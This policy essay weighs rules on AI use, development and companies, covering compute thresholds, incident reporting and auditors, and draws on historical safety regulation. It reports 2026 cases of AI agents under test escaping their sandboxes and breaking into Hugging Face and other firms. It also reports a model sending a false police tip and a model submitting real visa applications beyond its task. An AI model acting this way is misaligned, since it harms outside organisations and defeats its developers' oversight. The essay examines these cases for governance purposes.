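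Ball and Ramakrishnan's example doesn't match the text of the bill, Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709*. The bill exempted small businesses as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, which in many industries includes firms with several hundred employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this exemption before giving the example. To be a "substantial factor" in a decision, a factor also had to carry more weight than any other, and help with drafting a job description rarely would. The bill's definition of a consumer excluded people acting in an "employment context", so it is unclear whether the bill protected job applicants.

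A large employer would have had more reason to worry, because the platform's algorithm may well be the most important factor in who learns about a vacancy. A cautious lawyer might have recommended an assessment. The bill also regulated development, by requiring developers to keep detailed records of the data they used to train generative AI.

One could reply that a better-drafted bill would avoid the problem, and Texas did write a narrower one. According to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, the sponsor filed a slimmer version in March 2025 that no longer mentioned high-risk systems. It has been in force since January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) now prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. The law requires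 no impact assessments, and a company isn't liable merely because someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. The state also can't fine anyone over a system that nobody has deployed.

An employer can now post a job advertisement in Texas without any paperwork under this law. But the legislature removed the burden by giving up much of the protection. If a hiring program rejects qualified women because of flawed training data, the employer hasn't broken the Texas AI law unless it intended to discriminate, and the law specifies that unequal results alone don't prove intent. (Other discrimination laws may still apply.)

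New York City tried something in between. Since July 2023 it has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of hiring software, but only if the software largely determines the decision or outweighs every other factor. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers can decide for themselves whether their software is influential enough for the law to apply.

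## Which AI risks would rules on development or on companies reach?

An employer in New York can hire an auditor to check whether a recruitment program rejects too many women, but neither could easily tell whether the model inside the program would deceive its users in a situation the audit didn't cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is a deeper problem with use rules than the paperwork. A model that tends to deceive people acquired that tendency in training, and users can do little to detect or correct it. Users may also be the victims, and a rule on how they use AI does not protect them from a model that blackmails them.

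### The case for acting before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for rules that apply before a model reaches the public. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that models can develop dangerous abilities their developers did not expect, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that abilities spread once other people steal, copy or reproduce a model. They proposed risk assessments and outside testing before release, a register so that governments would know who was building what, and a regulator with power to enforce these standards, possibly through licences.

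The argument from copying depends on timing, because nobody can recover a model's weights once others have copied them. If a developer publishes the weights and discovers days later that the model can help make a weapon, a use rule can punish people who exploit this but cannot withdraw the model. A thief who takes the weights during training causes the same problem without any release. Only a rule that applies earlier, such as a duty to test the model before release and guard its weights, could prevent either.

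Acting early makes it harder to judge the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's abilities are hardest to assess during training and may not be settled until training ends. An inspector who arrived halfway through might not be able to tell how dangerous the finished model would be, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's experts couldn't tell in 1956 whether the Fermi 1 reactor would be safe.

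### Tests that reached other companies

In 2023, the idea that a model could do harm before its release was mostly a forecast. Between July and September 2026, four leading developers disclosed or confirmed that models under test had entered outside organisations' computers without permission.

In the largest incident, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were mainly trying to get past the test.

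Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company later found a fourth, from January. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also had a similar incident while testing a Claude model that it had deliberately connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

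No customer was involved in these incidents, so a rule on what customers may do with AI would not have applied. A use rule could also cover developers, who were using the models themselves, by forbidding anyone to run an agent where it might attack strangers. But such a rule would dictate how companies test their models, so it would in effect be a development rule. A product rule would not have helped much either, because OpenAI and Anthropic had run the models with fewer safeguards than their products have, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

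These 2026 incidents also complicate the case for compulsory testing, because the tests themselves caused the damage. The EU already requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. A law that requires tests also needs to specify how developers must contain them, much as the FAA normally restricts early test flights to areas over water or thinly populated land.

Developers also cannot rely on tests to find the problem. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, meaning that they did not behave as the company intended. They tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe. In a later simulation, the worst of the models took severely harmful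 actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

### Would existing law be enough?

Breaking into computers is already illegal, and people injured by a careless company can sue it. Supporters of use rules can fairly say that AI developers have no exemption from either. But the main federal hacking law fits poorly, because it generally requires a person to have gained access intentionally, and there is no sign that anyone at these companies meant their models to attack outsiders.

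Negligence fits better, because a court can ask whether a reasonable company would have isolated its tests more carefully. But victims can sue only if they know what happened, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion. This is the problem Shavell described, in which an injurer escapes suit. The victims learned who was responsible only because the company investigated and told them.

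Governments can sue too. Iowa's claim over OpenAI's testing was one of the first, and on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical report and the independent investigation it published.

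California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the total would be $1.75 million, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) explains that the larger threats are losing the profits from the practices in question and being ordered to change them. Such an order would amount to a development rule that a judge writes after the harm has occurred and that binds only that company.

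The case therefore supports part of the reply. Existing law can probably reach careless testing, but it is slow and depends on information the developer holds. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

A law on AI development has to say which models it covers, and most recent ones count the arithmetic operations used in training. For a typical language model, that number is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁶ operations. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, in which case *N* counts only that fraction.)

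President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California adopted the same number in SB 1047 and SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about a fifth of the threshold. No research showed that models became dangerous at that point. The measure still had advantages, because larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models, a developer could calculate the total before starting, and only rich companies could afford to exceed the threshold.

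The link between training compute and ability soon weakened. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Such a model does better when it uses more computing power to answer, but the threshold doesn't count computation after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations but beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at both.

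Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It notes that the faster growth roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. The timing is only suggestive of a link, since the growth sped up some months before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1.

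Better algorithms weaken the threshold just as they weaken chip controls. If they again cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model as capable as one that needs 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 9 × 10²⁵ next year, and the law would not cover it.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is below the threshold in SB 53. Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. If so, SB 53 still covers the company. But the law's duty to publish a safety report with each new frontier model would not apply to the models below the threshold, even if they were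 among the most capable in the world.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that a trigger based only on 10²⁶ operations might miss capable models, and that since June Anthropic had proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, for large developers. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds a year, this tenfold reduction would help for about two years. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

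The number is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or training runs that failed. If a model keeps learning after release, its total might never stop growing. And if a covered model produces a more efficient design, it is unclear whether a smaller model built to that design should also be covered. Different states might answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with the chips it designed for China.

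Alternatives to a compute threshold also have faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which is important to the models that weakened the compute threshold. A law could instead cover any model with a proven dangerous ability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. The federal order of June 2026 partly avoids that problem by having the government run the test.

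### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to identify frontier companies instead of frontier models. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. By their count, five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and legislators can follow those firms' spending more easily than their training methods.

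They contrast banking and insurance, their main precedents, with medicines. Once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer can do little that would make it more dangerous. A bank account can become risky overnight if the bank's internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A hosted AI model is more like a bank account, because its developer keeps changing it, attackers keep finding ways around its safeguards, and hundreds of millions of people may depend on it. The bank comparison fits open-weight models less well, because after someone has downloaded a model, the developer has about as much control over that copy as a drug company has over a pill it has sold.

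A rule on companies could cover risks that have little to do with any one model's size. For example, a company might fail to protect a research secret that would let a foreign government build a powerful model. It might also run hundreds of small models that together are more dangerous than a single large one. The rule also avoids arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company could report any dangerous abilities it has found, both at regular intervals and before any especially risky decision.

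The table compares three simple versions of the rules. "Yes" means that the rule could apply, and says nothing about whether it would work.

| Risk | Development rule for models above 10²⁶ operations | Company rule above $1 billion a year | Rule on customers' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large model attacks outsiders during a leading developer's test | Yes | Yes | No |
| A smaller model does the same | No | Yes | No |
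| An employee steals a leading developer's research secrets | No | Yes | No |
| A small company cheaply builds a dangerous model and publishes its weights | Probably not | No | Only once someone misuses it |
| A customer uses a leading developer's model for fraud | Only through required safeguards | Only through required safeguards | Yes |

The Hugging Face attack belongs in one of the first two rows, but it is unclear which, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of the research model responsible. IT之家 paraphrases McCandlish as saying that relying on the threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. His claim is weak evidence, because he also acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures. A rule on companies would not depend on the model's training compute.

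The fourth row shows the main gap, which Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. If models with dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a firm far below the spending trigger could release one that helps someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess capable models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

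A company rule might also miss contractors. An outside firm, Irregular, provided the test environments in the Google and Anthropic incidents. To cover such suppliers, a law that binds only companies spending $1 billion on AI would have to make those companies responsible for them. The law would not cover a government tester at all. Companies could try to evade it by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already treats firms under common control as one, and there are so few firms at the frontier that the split would be easy to spot.

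Companies that fall just outside a rule's definition can still endanger everyone else. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, investment banks such as Lehman Brothers did much of what commercial banks do without facing the same rules.

### Objections to rules on developers

The most common objection to strict rules is that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too weak to justify them. The incidents of 2026 show that capable agents can escape a test, but the known damage was limited. In the most serious of Anthropic's first three cases, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. A licensing authority set up on this evidence might concentrate on the wrong danger. The objection is weaker against duties to report incidents and isolate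 tests, which cost much less than a licence and would produce some of the missing evidence.

Rules can also protect established companies from competition. Several of the people who proposed licensing in 2023 worked for firms that could easily have afforded it, and large firms can influence technical standards to favour their own methods. A spending trigger would spare start-ups the cost of complying, as SB 53's revenue threshold largely does. Anthropic's support for a lower compute threshold is harder to explain as self-protection, although a reputation for safety also has commercial value. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

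The danger of political abuse depends on how much discretion officials have. Under a licensing system, they can block a launch without telling the company why, and Conner worries about this under the present federal arrangement. A duty to publish test results gives officials less power over a company, because it can comply without asking anyone's permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties for large developers that range from disclosure, through risk officers and independent auditors, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and the scope for abuse grows as the duties get stricter.

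Foreign open-weight models are a more serious difficulty. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack soon. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) adds that Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to build a dangerous model. An American rule can't stop a criminal from downloading Chinese weights, so the objection is strong for misuse of released models. It is much weaker for accidents inside American labs, because a rule could have covered the American developers whose tests went wrong in 2026, whatever anyone released in China.

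### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Rules on developers are of little use if nobody outside the company can check what happens inside it. Frontier auditing is meant to provide that check by having outside specialists examine a developer's models and safety practices, somewhat as accountants examine its books.

The Hugging Face incident was an early example. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their review showed that the attack was much larger than outsiders had believed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent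 investigations into why agents misbehave, including searches of training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred there.

Outside scrutiny helped at Anthropic even before it was finished. The company found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree.

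Embedded evaluators stay longer and don't wait for an incident. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups that allow it to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

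Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas these evaluators are there because the companies agreed to admit them, and they can't order a company to stop a test or delay a release. The nuclear industry's own inspectors had little effect at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant. A rule on companies could give AI evaluators similar support by requiring large developers to admit them and allowing a regulator to act on what they find. The regulator would also need to choose or approve the evaluators, since developers could otherwise avoid the strictest ones.

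## Can AI rules wait for accidents, as earlier safety rules did?

Congress passed the main safety laws for steamboats, aircraft and cars only after years of use and many deaths, but it did not wait for these before regulating nuclear power.

| Technology | First deaths in the United States | Main federal statute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1816 | 1838, replaced by a stronger one in 1852 | 22 years, or 36 |
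| Aircraft | 1908 | 1926 | 18 years |
| Cars | 1899 | 1966 | 67 years |
| Nuclear reactors | 1961, at an army test reactor | 1954 | The statute came 7 years earlier |

The gaps make Congress look slower than it was, because the country had only a few thousand cars in 1899 and hardly any aircraft in 1908. Waiting also let lawmakers learn from accidents. By 1852 they knew a good deal about why boilers burst that they had not known 20 years earlier. Whether AI rules can also wait depends on how much people could learn from AI accidents and how much harm those accidents would do.

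### What made accidents instructive

When a boiler burst, everyone on the dock saw it and knew which boat it belonged to. The explosion could kill only people nearby, and an investigator could collect the pieces. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million looking for the fuselage on the seabed, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The search was worth the money because other Airbuses were still flying with the same speed sensors. If the design had changed every few weeks, the findings would have applied to an aircraft no longer in use.

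Investigators also need to be independent of whoever made the mistake, but independence doesn't give them the power to fix it. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB, which investigated the accident, made 33 recommendations to the FAA. The NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of them unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require a system that, according to the NTSB's chair, could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision.

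AI meets only some of these conditions. Many of its harms are hard to see. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program knows only about their own rejection, and even a developer can miss what its own model does. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

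Harm is easiest to trace to its source when the model runs on its developer's computers, where there are logs, and much harder to trace with open weights. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might have no record of it.

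A bad boiler endangered one boat, but AI models are copied, so a fault in a popular one is present in every conversation at once, with no natural limit on the damage. If the model is hosted, though, the developer can correct every user's copy on the same day.

Frequent updates let a developer fix a fault quickly, but they can also make an investigation obsolete before it is finished. A report on why a model misbehaved in July may be of little use for understanding its replacement in September, unless the cause lies in something the two share, such as the training method.

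AI produces many minor incidents to learn from, which is one advantage it has over steamboats. August's *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of them by late September 2026. How much these incidents can reveal about a rare disaster is partly a statistical question.

### How many trials without failure are enough?

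Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, which gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the tester needs about 3/*p* trials.

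The RAND study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show that it kills people no more often than this, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

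Common harms are much easier to measure. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, with two deaths. That is too few deaths to support any comparison with human drivers, though Issues in Science and Technology calls it "a somewhat better rate than human drivers". At the human rate, there would have been about 2.2 deaths over the same distance. The standard 95 per cent interval around Waymo's figure runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, so its cars could be several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. Its injury record can provide much better evidence.

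One reply is to use more cars. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is true, but a fleet of that size would be carrying the public, so the cars would be released before the test showed whether they were safe enough.

Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would put a car on the road without taking many precautions first, so we should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already provide. This is the better objection, and regulators approve airliners on much the same basis. But a large AI model, unlike an airliner, has no parts with known failure rates, so the evidence from before release is weaker and more depends on experience after release.

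For small harms that people notice, AI developers can get that experience faster than any carmaker. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a day without a certain obvious fault, its developers can conclude that the fault occurs in fewer than about one conversation in 33 million. But the formula assumes somebody notices every failure. If users and developers catch only one in ten, it takes ten times as many trials to support the same conclusion.

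The method does not work for catastrophes. Suppose a government would accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI causes a national-scale disaster. Showing that the risk is that low would take 30,000 years without one, and a single failure would be the disaster the test was meant to rule out. The formula also assumes that the system and the conditions stay the same, so strictly speaking, each new model restarts the count. A long period without a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence that none is coming.

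### Near misses

Near misses partly fill this gap because they are much more common than disasters. If a certain kind of disaster happens about once per 1,000 near misses, a regulator who counts near misses will have evidence roughly 1,000 times sooner. Aviation's confidential reporting system is based on this idea. Counting near misses works only if they have the same causes as the disaster, and nobody knows the ratio of near misses to disasters for a kind of disaster that has never happened. It also helps little against deliberate attacks, since a competent attacker may leave no near misses to count.

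August, who audits AI systems, describes a typical near miss. A university asked her to review a chatbot that answered general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. She found that it had been opening students' personal records, though it did nothing with them. The university's engineers had already seen this in the access logs and fixed it. They made no official record because no rule required one, so another university whose chatbot had the same fault would have learned nothing from the incident.

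In October 2026 three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published a definition that would probably cover this case. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if it affects no outsider. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

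The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent. That makes the counts more useful, because those cases need different remedies from cases where a model exceeded its task unprompted. In an unprompted case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

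### What developers have to report

The three agencies' guidance is voluntary. They ask developers to preserve evidence, work out what went wrong and notify the government. A White House task force went further that month and said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for this.

The binding duties are mostly in state and European law. Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting reporting requirements for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

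In California, developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a state website, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, the National Law Review reports. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received or what they contain.

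California's SB 53 did not cover the biggest incident of its first year. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the British-American research group GovAI, reports that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. One likely reason is that SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Under a rule like that, companies must report accidents but not most of the warning signs. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said the gap was a mistake in an interview for *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

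OpenAI did notify the European authorities. But GovAI notes that EU law doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with each other. Under the EU's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, which starts in December 2027, a near miss that harmed nobody would not count as a serious incident, August points out.

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news stories. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of harm that people submit. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. The increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous, because more people were using it and more journalists were writing about it. To calculate an incident rate, a researcher would also need to know how often people used each system without trouble, and only the companies have that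 figure.

So far the most informative reports have come from outside the mandatory schemes. According to GovAI, the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI developers, and the companies those developers' agents had broken into. This is a poor way to learn from incidents, because a company that stays silent may escape notice.

California is already revising its approach, following much the same sequence as steamboat regulation but in months. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom told state agencies to draw up new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps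 towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### An investigation board for AI

GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and anything that goes wrong in training, testing or internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases. Developers would have to keep specified data, fix the faults and show that they had done so, and regulators would make sure the rest of the industry heard about them. The requirement to follow up addresses the weakness that the NTSB's dispute with the FAA exposed, since a third of a board's recommendations may not be carried out if it has no power to enforce them.

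Higgins proposes adding a button to every AI product that lets users report unsafe answers to both the company and a shared safety body. This would produce a lot of data cheaply. Many of the reports would be trivial, though, and users can't report a fault they don't recognise.

Getting companies to report candidly is the hardest problem for any of these schemes. Hoefer points out that a frank report may set out what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. GovAI suggests pilot schemes that protect companies that report early and honestly, but victims might then lose evidence they need in court. American aviation law has a reasonable compromise, which keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits but lets the parties use the factual records. An AI board could do the same, provided that developers had to preserve the records.

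Reporting duties that apply only to large developers would also miss much of what happens with open models and the agents people build from them. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that covers these too. The reports would have to come from victims, security researchers and users, because often no developer is able to know what happened.

### Shared lessons for robotaxis

Robotaxis are a useful test of these ideas because there are few companies and the crashes are easy to see. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report and eventually closed. Eight months after that crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, also tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier into five parked cars.

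Aleksandar Bauranov, who describes both crashes in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the second company should have been required to learn from the first. He wants NHTSA, the car safety regulator, to have a power like the FAA's, so that when one company's cars behave dangerously, it can order every operator to test for the same behaviour and correct it by a deadline. He would also extend NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which leaves out near misses, to events such as sensor failures and remote takeovers by human staff.

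Companies write different software, so they may learn little from one another's faults. Bauranov answers that the orders would specify what the car must not do and leave each company to find its own fix, which seems right for a case like dragging. It is more awkward that Waymo provides more than 95 per cent of American robotaxi rides, so for now most of the lessons will come from its own accidents. A separate problem is that Waymo has failed to stop repeating them. Its cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in the last school year. NHTSA also lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, so it may not have enough people to use a new power.

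### Continuous monitoring instead of a single test

The computer scientist Stoica (2026) objects to certifying models in advance in the Fortune commentary *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. Stoica would keep testing before release as a baseline but put most of the effort into independent assessment of how systems behave in use. Duties would grow with a system's autonomy and reach, and companies that monitored honestly and fixed faults quickly would get some legal protection.

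This deals well with frequent updates, since a certificate issued in May says little about a model that its developer changed in June. It is also how a regulator would collect the large numbers of ordinary trials that the statistics call for. (Stoica has a stake in the idea as executive chairman of Arena, a company that evaluates AI models.)

The weakness of monitoring is that it finds a harm only after it has started. That is acceptable for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but not for one that helps someone release a pathogen. Monitoring AI systems after their public release would also have missed that summer's incidents, which happened during testing. August proposes to close that gap with compulsory audits of test environments, along with registration before release and a fixed legal deadline for reports. Her own business is auditing, so she stands to gain from compulsory audits, but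 the summer's incidents support her case for them.

Stoica's comparison with people is less convincing. Society can wait until a person commits a crime because one person can usually do only limited harm and fears punishment. A model that thousands of strangers can copy has no such limit on the harm it can do, and it does not fear punishment.

### Acting early on a guess

The best argument against early rules is that lawmakers don't yet know what to require. The steamboat Act of 1838 required sound boilers without specifying a test, and had no measurable effect. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was a guess that failed within about two years. Even nuclear regulators, who licensed reactors in advance, concentrated on equipment and paid too little attention to operators until the accident at Three Mile Island.

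But a decision to wait also rests on a guess. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. It is worth paying for if it cuts the annual chance of the disaster by more than 1 in 10,000. Anyone who opposes it as too expensive must believe the reduction is smaller, and no accident record could show that either. The case for early rules is weaker where an accident would be survivable and easy to trace, because waiting for one would do less harm and regulators would learn more from it.

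How easily a government can undo a rule also matters. The recombinant DNA guidelines did little lasting damage because the National Institutes of Health could relax them as evidence came in, whereas Britain needed new Acts of Parliament to loosen the Red Flag Act. Kalra and Paddock thought that uncertainty about self-driving cars would persist whatever the tests showed, so they recommended rules designed to change with the technology. An early duty to report near misses fits that advice, because it is easy to repeal and produces evidence for deciding what should follow.

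### What a historical comparison can establish

All of this is reasoning from old technologies to a new one. In the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, the comparison with nuclear history serves several purposes that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike.

Nuclear history gives researchers concepts they can apply to AI. Some have used theories of nuclear deterrence, for instance, to describe how rival states might threaten each other's AI projects. It also offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One of the works says the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and concludes that an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead would probably fail too. Nuclear history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously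 considered handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

Many of the works discuss whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear materials. Several conclude that inspectors could not track software in the same way, which is a reason to look at chips instead.

Hatz's review is weaker evidence that the comparison is right. She included only works that made recommendations for AI and engaged closely with a nuclear case or theory, so authors who considered and rejected the comparison are less likely to appear. The 43 works she found use nuclear history, but that doesn't show that their recommendations are good. Some of the authors acknowledge the limits. Nuclear history happened only once, and nobody can rerun it with different rules.

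The same caution applies to steamboats, cars and aircraft. People write histories of technologies that killed many passengers or frightened governments, and seldom of those that worried officials but turned out to be harmless. A list drawn from those histories will make early regulation look wiser than it would in a fair sample. Lawmakers can still use the list to decide what to check about AI, such as whether anyone would notice an accident and whether its damage would be limited, but they can't use it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.
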